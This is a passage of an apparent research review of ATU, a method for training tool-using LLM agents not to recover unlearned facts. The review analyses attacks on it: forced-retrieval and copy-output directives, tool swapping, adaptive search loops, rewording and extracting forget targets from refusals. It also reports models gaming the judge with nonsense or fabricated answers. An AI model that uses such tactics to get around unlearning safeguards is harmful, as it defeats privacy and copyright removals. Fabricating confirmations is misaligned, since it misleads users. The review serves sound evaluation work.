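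With its usual judge, ATU reduced recovery about twice as much as refusal tuning or trajectory-level DPO did. It took 1.8 times as long to train as refusal tuning and 1.5 times as long as DPO, so it also reduced recovery more per hour (10.7 points against 7.9 and 7.8). However, it did the most damage to neighbouring knowledge, with a loss of 4.8 points compared with 0.1 for DPO. A provider who cares a lot about preserving nearby facts could reasonably choose DPO. It isn't clear whether the simpler methods would catch up with the same training time.

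ATU's lead disappears with the Qwen3-8B judge. Its forget score is then 60.0, no better than refusal tuning's, although ATU keeps more neighbouring knowledge. Its advantage over simpler training seems to depend at least as much on a good judge as on reinforcement learning.

To check the judges, two people scored 72 trajectories with the same scales. They gave identical scores to 71 and settled the last by discussion, so the scales are clear enough for people to apply. The Qwen2.5-7B judge matched the sign of their score (positive, zero or negative) on 83.3% of the trajectories and the exact score on 63.9%. The Qwen3-8B judge matched the sign on 61.1% and the Qwen3-4B judge on 58.3%. The judge that agreed best with people also produced the best forgetting, but the Qwen3-8B judge produced a worse forget score than the Qwen3-4B judge despite agreeing with people slightly more often.

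The judge is the only source of reward, so 12 wrong signs in 72 is a lot. Some errors do no harm. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so if the judge is equally harsh on all four runs, the error cancels out. Errors that change the order of the runs are worse. In the worked group, suppose the judge misses the leak and gives the last run +0.3 for an ambiguous reply. The advantages become about 1.19, −0.51, −1.08 and +0.40. Training would then encourage the run that gave the answer and most strongly discourage the one that found the fact and withheld it.

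### A short course with few tools

The main GRPO run lasted 128 steps. With a batch size of one question and four attempts per question, that would be roughly 512 trajectories, split between forget and retain questions. Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026) trained for 1,500 steps in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a study of reward design for unlearning without tools.

ATU's graded scale probably helps with such a short run. Zaradoukas and colleagues compared PURGE's all-or-nothing reward with a graded one, exp(−n/τ), where n is the number of times forbidden terms occur and τ sets how quickly the reward falls. The graded reward reached similar forgetting in as little as a third of the time. By the end of training it had no advantage, and its score on direct questions was slightly worse (38.2 against 36.5, where lower is better).

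ATU's rewards show little sign of steady progress. The mean reward was −0.65 over the first ten steps, −0.43 over the last ten, and −0.44 overall. The average after the first ten steps was therefore about −0.42, so any improvement came early. Ten questions are too few to say much about the start or end of training, and the figures mix forget and retain questions, but the typical run was still receiving a penalty when training stopped.

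The model may have learned nothing from many of the 128 steps. In 14 of them, the mean reward was +1.0, which is only possible if all four runs earned the maximum and therefore had zero advantage. Chen and colleagues report that most groups with identical rewards were uniformly negative. If each step handled one group, then more than 14 other steps had uniformly negative rewards, and the rewards gave no signal in more than 28 steps, over a fifth of the total, despite the adjusted groups.

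They also checked whether the model was cheating by earning full marks with replies of fewer than 15 tokens (words or parts of words), and found no such replies among the perfect steps. The check does not cover longer replies that the judge overrates, and they acknowledge that it cannot rule out every form of reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing what the trainers wanted.

The environments were also narrow, since training used a limited set of retrieval and utility tools and the model could generate at most 128 tokens at a time. Replacing the search tools with others of the same type did not undo the gains, but Chen and colleagues warn that the training may not carry over to tools that return richer evidence, longer documents or text formatted to get round the defence.

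### False answers that count as forgetting

Refusals, confident falsehoods and nonsense all get a forget score of zero. Two of the published runs after Stage 2 produced confident falsehoods or nonsense rather than refusals.

In one case (Case 3 in the paper), the model was asked who wrote *The Lurking Fear and Other Stories*, a collection that influenced Stephen King. The answer is H. P. Lovecraft. The model searched a film database, which returned *The Very Hungry Caterpillar and Other Stories* and a film title with Lovecraft's name in it. It then answered Ramsey Campbell and added that "external knowledge confirms" this, although nothing it had retrieved supported that answer.

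This run counts as a success because Lovecraft's name is missing from the final answer. During training the judge would probably have marked it down, since the model searched for the answer and the name came up in the results. Before Stage 2, a search for the same title had led the model to Lovecraft. The model may have chosen a film database for a question about a book by accident, but the reward scale also favours searches like this, which are less likely to turn up the fact.

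In the other run (Case 4), the model had to complete Stephen King's nickname, the King of Horror. After Stage 2 it called no tool and answered "abilia", which is not a word. The forget scale gives +1.0 to a reply that reveals nothing and +0.3 to an ambiguous one, so the judge would probably have rewarded this answer. Only the retain scale penalises wrong or invented answers. In a third published run, the model did better and asked which King the user meant.

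Stage 2 only partly explains the fabricated answers. The NPO model was already inventing authors without tools, and Lin and colleagues describe the same effect in AUBench, where unlearned models replace the lost fact with a fabricated one instead of declining to answer. Stage 2 does nothing to discourage fabrication on forget questions.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the aim. A publisher who wants a model to stop reproducing a book's contents may not mind if it says something false instead. A user would be better off with a refusal, particularly because the model claimed to have confirmed its answer. People comparing methods can't tell from the forget score what the model has learned to do. Neither that score nor three runs can show how common false answers are.

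Balbastre and colleagues show how misleading such a score can be. They trained 3B models with different rewards, then used a separate model to check whether replies to held-out questions revealed information about the target. A reward for avoiding listed words did better on the RWKU forget score, cutting it by 0.32, compared with 0.26 for a reward for refusing (medians over ten targets, on a scale from 0 to 1). But the median share of replies that revealed information was 33% for models trained with the word list and 0% for models trained to refuse.

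They also found an equivalent of "abilia". A 7B model being trained to refuse questions about Marlon Brando instead learned to reply "This method is transformative", which the refusal detector accepted. Their rubric for useful answers has a separate mark for filler, malformed output and fake names, which caps a reply's score at 0.2. ATU's forget scale could include a similar rule, but the judge would then have to tell invented answers from harmless ones. That may be too hard for a model that already gets the sign wrong on one trajectory in six.

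### What the model learns to recognise

The judge has the reference answer, but the released model has no list of forbidden facts. It can rely only on features of a run that predicted a penalty during training. On forget questions, these would include the target's name or a familiar description, a search request about the target, and a retrieved passage that answers the question directly. On retain questions, using the same search tools could earn +1.0, so the model has to tell the two kinds of question apart, often within the same subject.

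To avoid recovering unlearned knowledge through tools, a model must still recognise the target. If it had lost every trace of Stephen King, it would have no grounds for treating a passage about him as off limits. The reward in *RULE* favours refusals that mention the person concerned, so that the model stays aware of what it is refusing. ATU does not require the name, but its training also depends on the model connecting a question or a search result with the target.

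The training is most likely to work against a deployer whose questions resemble the forget set and whose tools return the fact in roughly the form of the reference answer. But when a question looks like a retain question, the model has learned to search, read the results and answer helpfully. The judge also scored each question separately, so it would not have penalized the model for answering a series of questions that each look harmless, even if the answers together revealed the fact.

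## Choosing tools and forcing their use

Chen and colleagues ran their main tests with one set of tools and one set of standing instructions. The deployer in their threat model can change both, and can keep trying new set-ups against a fixed model once the provider has released the weights. A model that resists recovery in a typical agent may therefore still fail in the best agent that a persistent deployer can find.

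### The deployer's search problem

A configuration c = (p, T, D) consists of the prompt p that goes with each question, the set of tools T, and the sources D behind those tools. The deployer is looking for the configuration with the highest expected recovery,

R(B) = max E[S(y_c(x))]

where x is a forget question, y_c(x) is the model's final answer under configuration c, and S measures how much of the forgotten answer it contains. E averages over the questions and over the randomness in the model's replies. The maximum runs over the permitted configurations that the deployer can find with a budget B, which could be money, time or a number of runs. If Lin and colleagues' worst-case definition used the same score, it would be the limit of R(B) for a deployer with no budget constraint.

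Even a small agent can be configured in many ways. Chen and colleagues name at least seven retrieval tools that a model could use on questions about famous people: a web search, two page readers, and searches of Wikipedia, Wikidata, a film database and a local database of summaries. These seven tools have 127 non-empty combinations. Pairing each combination with one of six instruction options (the five that Chen and colleagues tested, or none) gives 762 configurations, without any new prompts or sources. Their published attacks on the trained model cover seven configurations: the usual tools with each of the six instruction options, and one altered set of tools.

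The deployer can also use a different configuration for each question. Suppose the model can answer six out of ten questions with an encyclopedia and six with a book database, with only two questions in common. Either tool alone recovers 60% of the answers, but a deployer who always uses the right tool for each question recovers all of them.

### Propose, run, score, keep the best

Unlike a fixed list of attacks, an adaptive search uses early results to decide what to try next. *REBEL* (2026) describes such a search for unlearned models that have no tools. One language model proposes a batch of prompts to wrap around a question, the unlearned model answers each of them, and a judge gives every answer a leakage score from 0 to 1. If no prompt succeeds, the first model receives the highest-scoring ones and writes variations on them. The cycle repeats until an attack works or the budget runs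 out.

The same loop could search over tools, with each variation adding a tool, removing one or changing the instructions for using them. For example, Chen and colleagues' trained model gave the wrong name when it looked for the author of *The Lurking Fear and Other Stories* in a film database. A deployer who saw this could remove the film database and run the question again with the encyclopedia.

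The loop saves effort because it drops bad configurations early. Chen and colleagues' data contains 47 forget questions about Stephen King. Running all 762 configurations on all 47 would take 35,814 runs. A deployer could instead try every configuration on five questions, the best 76 on twenty questions, and the best eight on all 47. That takes 5,706 runs, about a sixth as many. The shorter search can miss the best configuration, since a good configuration may do badly on only five questions by chance.

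### Adaptive attacks on image classifiers

The distinction between fixed and adaptive attacks comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as photographs, altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is fully specified. The attacker knows how the defence works and is restricted only by the threat model. If the defence then changes, the attack has to take the new version into account.

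The paper also recommends running many attacks and averaging the scores of the best attack on each image, instead of reporting the single attack with the best average. This is the same as choosing a tool for each question. The average of the best scores on each image is always at least as high as the best average from any single attack.

Defences against adversarial examples had a poor record. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that few defences designed to withstand adaptive attacks had succeeded, and that other researchers quickly showed most proposals to be incorrect. They attributed this in large part to the difficulty of evaluating security. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences published at leading machine-learning conferences. The defences' creators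 had tried to test them with adaptive attacks, but their evaluations were incomplete.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. A loop like *REBEL*'s, which runs by itself, need not contradict this, because it adapts only within the space of attacks that somebody gave it. A loop that only swaps one search engine for another, for example, will never find that an instruction to copy tool output works better, though a person who had read how ATU rewards the model might think of it.

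The history is a reason to be wary of ATU's robustness, but it isn't evidence that ATU will fail. One difference between unlearning and image classification makes the attacker's job harder. A deployer who asks for a forgotten fact may not recognise the right answer, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can tell from the wrong label that the attack has worked.

### Searching without the answer

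Evaluations rarely reveal this difficulty because the evaluator has the answers, whereas a deployer who had them would often not need to recover them. In *REBEL*, the judge compares each reply with the hidden answer, and the resulting score guides the search. Chen and colleagues also score every run against a reference answer.

Suppose a deployer runs one question under five configurations, and each has a 30% chance of producing the right answer, independently of the others. An evaluator who counts the question as recovered if any attempt is right will record a success with probability

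1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

How much of this the deployer gets depends on what the model does when it fails. If it refuses, the deployer can discard the refusals and keep whatever answer is left, which also works 83% of the time. If it invents a different false answer each time, the deployer can look for an answer that comes up more than once, but the right answer does so only 47% of the time. If it keeps inventing the same false answer, looking for repeated answers will favor the wrong one. So the fabricated answers that some unlearned models give are bad for users but may protect the unlearned knowledge better than refusals do.

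Agreement between sources is a better sign, provided the sources are independent. Websites copy from one another, and in Lin and colleagues' benchmark, several matching pages about one author would all repeat the same profile.

The deployer can also check whether an answer appears in the text that the tools returned. In the *Lurking Fear* run, an automated check would have flagged Ramsey Campbell as unsupported and might have suggested H. P. Lovecraft, whose name was in the film database's results.

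The deployer could also tune the agent on facts they already know, such as where Stephen King was born. They could choose the tools and prompt that best recover twenty such facts, then use the same setup for questions whose answers they don't know. Nobody seems to have tested how well this carries over. A configuration chosen on birthplaces might do badly on questions about the plots of novels.

The missing answers matter least in Chen and colleagues' copyright scenario if the developer's database contains the book, because the developer can check any answer against the text. They matter more for obscure facts on the live web, where an evaluator's score may be well above what a deployer could confidently recover.

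### Replacing tools with similar ones

In one of their two experiments closest to an adaptive attack, Chen and colleagues replaced several retrieval tools with others of the same type and kept the models, questions, agent program and scoring the same. Tavily, a web search service, replaced DuckDuckGo. TMDB replaced the film database IMDb, and DBpedia, which holds structured facts extracted from Wikipedia, replaced Wikidata. They did not retrain the model on the new tools. The test used Qwen-3-4B and the RWKU questions about famous people.

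| Model and tools | Forget score | Forget questions with a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| NPO only, original tools | 68.6 | 76.6% |
| NPO only, replacement tools | 64.0 | 69.8% |
| NPO and ATU, original tools | 47.5 | 63.6% |
| NPO and ATU, replacement tools | 46.7 | 58.4% |

After ATU's second stage of training, recovery was no higher with the replacement tools than with the original ones. If the model had learned only to avoid particular tool names or output formats, the new tools should have brought much of the recovery back. Chen and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model learned something more general.

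The replacement was a weak attack, though. The model with NPO alone scored 4.6 points lower with the new tools, so a deployer who compared the two sets would have kept the old one. Like the old tools, the new ones returned search results, film titles and encyclopedic entries. Chen and colleagues describe the three replacements as examples and do not say whether they also replaced the local database of summaries, which was probably one of the easiest places to find the answers.

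This experiment tested whether the training transfers to unfamiliar tools. To test resistance to a deployer who chooses tools to recover unlearned knowledge, Chen and colleagues would have had to vary the kind of tool and keep the set that let the agent recover the most. For example, they could have tried the agent with only the local database, or with a service that returns a finished answer instead of a list of links.

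### Five instructions that force retrieval

In the other experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the original tools and added an instruction to the end of every question. They wrote five versions of the instruction, and each raised the share of forget questions with a tool call to 100%. The table gives the forget scores, with the change from the first row in brackets. The last column is calculated from the other two.

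| Kind of directive | NPO only | NPO and ATU | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 47.5 | 21.1 |
| Retrieve before answering | 89.9 (+21.3) | 59.6 (+12.1) | 30.3 |
| Treat retrieval as a mandatory audit and answer from the evidence | 78.7 (+10.1) | 44.3 (−3.2) | 34.4 |
| Name the target in the tool request | 80.6 (+12.0) | 50.6 (+3.1) | 30.0 |
| Copy the tool's output exactly | 71.1 (+2.5) | 57.7 (+10.2) | 13.4 |
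| Reproduce the search results word for word | 62.2 (−6.4) | 40.6 (−6.9) | 21.6 |

ATU lowered recovery under every directive, but not always to a low level. With the most effective directive, the trained model scored 59.6, slightly above the 57.7 that the original model scored without tools before unlearning.

That directive is also the most ordinary of the five. Many developers tell an assistant to look things up before answering because they want fewer false answers.

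Forced retrieval increases recovery partly because the model can no longer avoid leaking by skipping the search. Without a directive, the ATU model made no tool call on 36.4% of the forget questions. If the whole 12.1-point rise came from those questions, their scores rose by about 33 points on average, which is plausible.

The model with NPO alone already searched on 76.6% of the questions, so by the same calculation, its rise of 21.3 points would require its scores on the remaining 23.4% to go up by about 91 points, from almost complete failure to almost complete success. More likely, the directive also improved answers on questions where the model was already searching, perhaps by making it rely on what it found instead of on a damaged memory.

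The score of 89.9 is also far above the 74.6 that the original model reached with tools. However, 74.6 is a useful ceiling only for agents with the usual instructions. Chen and colleagues did not run the original model with the directives, so the ceiling under forced retrieval is unknown.

### Copying tool output

ATU helps least when the directive is to copy the tool's output exactly. Its advantage over NPO alone shrinks from the usual 21.1 points to 13.4, and the trained model scores 57.7. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ATU is not completely robust here but do not explain why.

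One possible reason is that Stage 2 trains the model on harmless tools, such as one that looks up an order, and rewards it for passing on the correct answer in the tool's output. A directive to copy tool output makes a question about Stephen King look more like one of these training tasks.

Copying a passage is also easier for the model than answering a question from it. To answer, the model has to find the relevant fact, and ATU trained it to withhold that fact when it belongs to the target. Copying the whole passage can reveal the fact without the model having to pick it out, and ROUGE-L recall does not penalise the extra text.

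The directive to reproduce search results word for word sounds almost the same, but it lowered recovery for both models. One explanation is that it prevents them from answering from memory. If the NPO model had only copied what its failed search for King's birthplace returned, it would have leaked nothing. Search results are also full of titles, links and fragments, so the answer may come late or not at all. If the tests had a limit like Stage 2's 128 tokens, it would have cut off a long copy before the answer appeared.

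The audit directive raised recovery for the NPO model but lowered it by 3.2 points for the ATU model. The directive requires an answer based on the evidence, so it would also discourage answers from memory. This may reduce recovery more for the ATU model if it has learned to write searches that find less, like the search for a book in a film database. But the decrease is small and could be noise.

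The two copying directives differ by 17.1 points for the ATU model, even though both force a tool call every time. One refers to the output of a tool and the other to search results, which may have led the model to call different tools. This small change in wording shifted the score by about as much as most of ATU's benefit. That is a strong argument against treating the highest of five scores as the limit of what a deployer could recover, because a sixth directive might recover much more.

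### What remains untested

Chen and colleagues call the directives adaptive, which is true in the sense that some directly target the behaviour that ATU trains. But they gave both models the same five directives and did not use the results to write more. They also varied the prompt and the tools separately. An optimising deployer would combine the directive that scored 59.6 with the one that names the target, then test the combination with different tools. The combination might recover more than either directive alone, or the longer instruction might confuse a small model.

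A search of preprints and the web up to early October 2026 found no work that optimises the choice of tools against ATU. The two newer benchmarks for unlearned agents do not fill this gap. Lin and colleagues list robustness to adaptive attacks among the things AUBench evaluates, but their main results cover only fixed conditions, and they say their scores do not establish resistance to adversarial extraction. Yu and colleagues also use fixed questions.

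The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that makes the limits of such tests explicit. A system passes only if the target's remaining influence stays below a set threshold for every listed route to the information, attack and time after unlearning, while the system's other abilities stay close to what they were. For ATU, the list of attacks would contain the five directives and one set of replacement tools. The times matter because a live search engine may return a page next month that it does not return today, and the deployer will still have the released model.

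## Rewriting the query

During a run, a deployer who has already chosen the tools and standing instructions can still reword the question that the model reads or the search request that it sends to a tool.

In one of Chen and colleagues' published runs, the model was asked after Stage 2 where "King" was born. It searched for "King's stories horror suspense", got results about thriller films, and asked which King the user meant. A deployer could add King's first name to the question. They could also leave the question unchanged and have the agent program replace the model's search request with "Stephen King birthplace" before it reaches the search engine. This second approach does not require the model's cooperation.

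Rewording the question can help because unlearning trains on a limited number of phrasings. If a new phrasing differs enough from them, the model may answer from memory, or search as it would for a permitted question. Rewording the request can also find better evidence, especially if Stage 2 has taught the model to write searches that find little. Leaving out the target's name makes the target harder for the model to recognise, but also harder for the search engine to find.

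Search agents can learn to reword their queries through the kind of reinforcement learning that ATU uses, if runs that end in the right answer are rewarded. The model then learns which queries find the right passage and learns to try new words after a failed search. The retain questions in Stage 2 give the model some of this practice. A deployer could also use a second model, one that never went through unlearning, to write the queries.

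### Scores by form of question

RWKU tests knowledge of its targets with three kinds of prompt: fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions, and adversarial phrasings meant to draw the fact out. The overall forget score combines all three. Chen and colleagues also report a score for each kind, and the table gives these scores for agents with tools before and after Stage 2.

| Model and Stage 1 method | Fill-in-the-blank | Direct | Adversarial |
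|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B, NPO | 48.2 → 12.5 | 78.3 → 58.3 | 69.9 → 52.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B, refusal tuning | 73.2 → 15.3 | 41.7 → 27.6 | 70.1 → 67.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B, DPO | 60.7 → 35.7 | 74.8 → 58.1 | 65.5 → 56.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B, gradient ascent | 37.4 → 32.9 | 39.8 → 22.5 | 74.2 → 66.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, NPO | 57.7 → 15.0 | 50.0 → 37.2 | 66.1 → 49.8 |
| Qwen-3-8B, NPO | 87.5 → 18.6 | 92.9 → 37.6 | 81.9 → 36.2 |

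The original Qwen-3-4B with tools scored 62.5 on blanks, 79.8 on direct questions and 74.1 on adversarial ones. After NPO and Stage 2, the agent scored 50 points lower on blanks but only about 21 points lower on each of the other two forms.

Refusal tuning gives the most lopsided result. Stage 2 lowered that model's score on fill-in-the-blank questions by 57.9 points but had almost no effect on adversarial questions, where the score fell by 2.9. The overall score of 52.2, which suggests moderate success, doesn't show this difference.

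After Stage 2, direct questions recover the most from three of the six models, adversarial questions from the other three, and fill-in-the-blank questions from none. A deployer who used the most effective form for each model would score about 4 to 15 points above the overall figure. This is only a rough guide to what rewording achieves, because the forms weren't scored on the same facts, and some of the gap may come from the facts themselves.

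Chen and colleagues introduce fill-in-the-blank questions with one instruction and both direct and adversarial questions with another. The large drop on blanks may also have occurred because the model learned to respond badly to the fill-in-the-blank instruction, whoever the question concerns. Separate scores for blanks about neighbouring people would show whether this happened, but they report only a combined score for neighbouring knowledge.

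### Nineteen new questions about Stephen King

A model could also do well on the forget set by learning its exact questions. To check, Chen and colleagues split the 47 forget questions about Stephen King into 28 for Stage 2 training and 19 for testing, with all three question forms in both groups. Training lowered the forget score on the 19 unseen questions from 52.6 to 36.8. The score fell from 75.0 to 50.0 on direct questions and from 50.0 to 33.3 on adversarial ones, but stayed at 33.3 on fill-in-the-blank questions. The score on neighbouring knowledge rose from 49.7 to 51.1.

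These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Assuming each answer was wholly right or wholly wrong, the percentages fit a test with three blanks, four direct questions and twelve adversarial ones, in which the agent answered ten questions correctly before Stage 2 and seven after it. If this reconstruction is right, the result depends on three questions. If only those three changed, they would all move in the same direction by chance one time in four.

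Chen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, though it does suggest that the model learned something beyond the exact wording of its training questions. But the unseen questions came from the same benchmark, concerned the same author and took the same three forms, so the test doesn't show how the model would handle a form that was absent from training. One way to test that would be to train the model on fill-in-the-blank and direct questions, then test it on adversarial ones.

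### Forgetting one form of a fact

Work on models without tools gives good reason to expect that unlearning will be less effective when a query takes a new form. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) tested models on real people from RWKU and measured how much unlearning reduced the probability of the right answer. Refusal tuning, which trains on questions and answers, had less effect as the test moved away from that form. It reduced the probability by 58% on direct questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions and 5% on multiple-choice questions.

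Gradient ascent, which trains on ordinary text about the target, did better on fill-in-the-blank questions, with a 49% reduction, but the reduction on multiple-choice questions was only 20%. Ye and colleagues attribute this to which words the training suppresses. Gradient ascent makes "1947" less probable after text about Stephen King's birth. But if a multiple-choice question lists 1947 as option A, the model only has to write "A", and the training didn't make that letter less probable.

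Ren and colleagues classify refusal tuning as suppression and gradient ascent as an attempt at removal. Both lost more than half of their effect when the questions became multiple-choice, so designing a method to remove knowledge doesn't guarantee that the forgetting will carry over to other question formats. Ye and colleagues also used an adversary they call very weak, who asks simple questions in various formats and never optimises the wording.

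A deployer who doesn't know the answer can't be sure of including it among the options in a multiple-choice question. A search tool could collect candidates, such as every year mentioned on a page about King, and the model could then pick one. An evaluator who looked for the words of the reference answer would miss this leak if the model replied "A" instead of "1947".

### Attacks and translations

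In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (August 2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues compared adversarial rewording with plain translation. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TOFU's invented authors, then made it unlearn two of them, who account for 40 questions. They used four unlearning methods: NPO; SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO; AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers; and RMU, which redirects the model's internal representations of the questions to be forgotten. None of the models had tools.

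Gupta and colleagues used *REBEL*'s loop, which revises prompts that fail, to run eight families of attack, including role-play, claims of authority, hypothetical framing and text for the model to complete. They tried each family on 40 questions and four unlearned models, which gave 1,280 judged responses. They counted an attack as successful if the judge's leakage score was above 0.2 out of 1.

Average success ranged from 72.8% for NPO to 84.3% for RMU, compared with 87.5% for the model without unlearning. Yet three of the four methods had scored above 0.91 out of 1 on a standard test that compares an unlearned model with one trained without the two authors. By Gupta and colleagues' measure, an attacker could still recover most of what it could recover without unlearning, even when the method had scored well on the standard test.

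Prompts in the "direct" family, which are nearly the same as the original question, succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. For three of the four models, that was better than the average over all eight families, so clever framing was not responsible for most of the success. Either the unlearning was weak even against nearly plain questions asked repeatedly, or the judge counted too many answers as successes.

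There is some evidence that the judge counted too many responses as successes. One of the researchers checked ten responses without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with it on seven. Two of the disagreements were false successes. In one, the model said that an invented author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer, and the judge scored this 0.739. The third disagreement was a real leak that the judge scored 0.190, just below the threshold. Gupta and colleagues chose the ten responses to cover a range of cases, so the sample does not give an error rate. They also show that the judge's scores correlate closely with word overlap (0.92), but a wrong answer in the right sentence pattern also has a lot of overlap. The study needs the success rate for a model that never learned about the two invented authors. If the judge counted many of that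 model's responses as successes, much of the 72.8% would be error.

Multiple-choice attacks had the lowest success rates, 45% to 70%, which seems to contradict Ye and colleagues. The two studies probably use "multiple-choice" for different kinds of prompt. The only multiple-choice prompt in the published audit is a request for a summary of possible answers, with no options listed, so the model could not leak the fact by choosing a letter.

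Translation recovered far less. Gupta and colleagues translated the same 40 questions into seven languages and counted a reply as a leak if its word overlap with the reference was above 0.3. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) were leaks. The rate was 10% for German questions, 5% for Spanish, and zero for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

Gupta and colleagues warn against equating the two figures, which do not show that adversarial wording is 25 times as effective as translation. The attacks got repeated attempts and a lenient judge, while the translations were plain questions scored by word overlap. A correct reply in Arabic would share almost no words with an English reference, so the zeros may partly reflect the scoring.

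### What refusals give away

All of these attacks start from a known question. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) asked whether an adversary could discover which questions a model had been made to forget. Their adversary knows some questions the model should still answer and can read the model's replies, but has neither the forget set nor the original model. Many unlearned models refuse in a recognisable way, so the adversary asks about many names in familiar question patterns, then concentrates on the names and patterns that produce unusual refusals.

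When the model had one forget target (a single name, or a pair of names in a dataset about relationships), this search identified it in every run across three datasets, three models and three unlearning methods. It recovered 86% to 95% of the forget questions, judged by topic. Of the questions it proposed, 58% to 68% were correct and the rest were false alarms. On TOFU, it needed 5,000 queries out of about 804,000 possible combinations of names and question patterns.

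On the dataset about relationships, NPO reduced word overlap with the forgotten answers to zero, but the search still recovered 96% of the questions. So even when a model no longer outputs an answer, the search can reveal that the provider wanted it removed, which may be sensitive if the provider was acting on a privacy request.

A refusal helps a deployer who lacks the answer because it distinguishes a fact that the provider removed from one that the model never knew. The deployer can then spend a limited budget on rewording the questions that matter. The refusal doesn't supply the answer, but knowing what to ask is a large part of finding it with a search engine, and the deployer can pass the question to a different model or search by hand.

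An agent's records might make the signal stronger. If the model says "I do not know" right after a tool has returned a passage with the answer, that points to both the forgotten question and the fact. Au and colleagues tested models without tools, so this is a guess about how their result extends to agents. Agents also refuse for ordinary reasons, such as a failed search, which would make refusals harder to interpret.

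ATU may strengthen the signal because it rewards refusals. But models trained with it sometimes give false or nonsensical answers instead, which a search for refusals would not reliably catch. Refusing more widely would blur the boundary, but the model would give fewer useful answers, and Au and colleagues found that their search could still identify the target when the model also refused neighbouring questions.

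Their search also needs permitted questions that mention the same people or things as the forgotten ones, and it can miscount the targets. When two TOFU authors had been forgotten, it always ranked both at the top, but for one pair it reported the correct number of targets in only four of nine runs.

### From questions to search requests

The results on rewording a question should apply, at least in part, to agents, because an agent's actions still depend on how its model responds to the question. The uneven scores after Stage 2 support this. The size of the effect is less certain, because a model without tools has to retrieve the fact from its weights, while an agent can get it from a page. For an agent, a new phrasing only needs to make the model search and report normally.

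Search requests are different because the search engine has not unlearned anything. Role-play and claims of authority affect a model's willingness to answer, but in a search box they would only add irrelevant words. The letter trick in multiple-choice questions has no equivalent in search. Rewording the request affects what the search finds and how the model treats a result it might otherwise recognise as forbidden.

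Translating a search request could work much better than translating a question did. Stephen King, unlike TOFU's invented authors, is widely covered in other languages, and a Spanish page would give his birthplace as Portland, Maine, in nearly the same words as the reference answer. Stage 2 might not generalise to a Spanish request followed by a Spanish passage. The 2.95% from Gupta and colleagues is not evidence for or against this, because their models could not search.

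The closest thing to a test of reworded requests is the directive that made Chen and colleagues' agents name the target when they searched. The agents recovered about nine points less with this directive than with a plain order to search, both before and after Stage 2. Since the gap was the same in both cases, it isn't evidence that ATU made the model more sensitive to the name. The directive also changed the question and forced a search, so it can't isolate the effect of the request. A cleaner experiment would keep the question fixed, let the program replace only the search words, and compare the final answers.

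### Training on more phrasings

A provider could train on many phrasings of each fact, so that fewer new ones fall outside what the training covers. This should help against close paraphrases. The small test on Stephen King suggests that Stage 2 generalizes to unseen questions of familiar kinds, and training on a wider mix of phrasings would presumably make it generalize further.

But that test also shows that varying the form of the training questions doesn't prevent every leak. The 28 training questions already included all three forms, and afterwards the agent still scored 50.0 on unseen direct questions. Unfamiliar phrasing can't be the main reason for those leaks, because the model had been trained on direct questions about the same man.

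Evaluations of models without tools also differ in how they vary the questions. *Cascade* (2026) tests 400 TOFU questions in five forms, with several prompts for some forms, for a total of 4,400 replies per model. It then averages the results across the five forms, which can mask leakage in one of them. *SAUL* (2026) writes one paraphrase per question and keeps the paraphrases out of training, to measure how far forgetting spreads to wordings not used in training. *OFMU* (2025) adds questions in a second language and questions that take several steps, and finds that gradient ascent makes a model forget some of this material only by ruining its usefulness.

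*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) takes the attacker's side and counts a fact as forgotten only if every paraphrase fails to recover it. It also tries placing three answered retain questions before the forget question, which encourages the model to keep answering. Scoring by the worst case raised the measured recall of every unlearning method tested. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) uses the same idea, giving each forget question the score

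J(q) = max J(q⁽ⁱ⁾)

where q⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th rewording of question q and J is a judge's score from 0 to 1. On retain questions it takes the average instead, because a paraphrase can lead to an equally valid answer in different words.

The maximum explains why wider training has to be very good to stop a persistent deployer. Suppose that training reduces the chance of a leak to 5% for each new phrasing, and that the phrasings succeed or fail independently. A deployer who tries 20 of them gets at least one leak with probability

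1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

To keep the overall chance of getting the right answer from at least one phrasing below 10%, training would have to reduce the chance per phrasing to about 0.5%. Real phrasings are not independent, so the true overall chance would probably be lower than 64%, and the deployer would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

Some methods try to work regardless of how a question is worded, instead of covering more wordings. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) adds a gate that compares each question with the forget material by meaning and steers the model away from that material when they match. On a Llama model with 1 billion weights, original and paraphrased questions gave identical results. This is roughly what one would expect, because the gate relies on a text-matching model trained to place paraphrases close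 together. The gate has to run alongside the language model, and a deployer who controls the agent program could leave it out.

Ye and colleagues' remedy changes the model's weights, so a deployer can't simply switch it off. It redirects the model's internal concept of the target to another one, so that a question about Stephen King, however phrased, draws on knowledge of Donald Trump. In tests without tools, they report much better forgetting across forms than with the standard methods. In an agent, the redirected model might misread a page about King or search for the wrong man. It might also copy "Portland, Maine" from the page, since copying doesn't require knowing who King is.

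## Chaining several tools

A deployer can ask for several facts that together imply the forgotten one, using a different tool for each, rather than rewording a direct question about it. Chen and colleagues did not test such chains, so the evidence comes from old work on databases, studies of unlearned models without tools, and studies of tool-using agents that had not undergone unlearning.

### A birthplace in three steps

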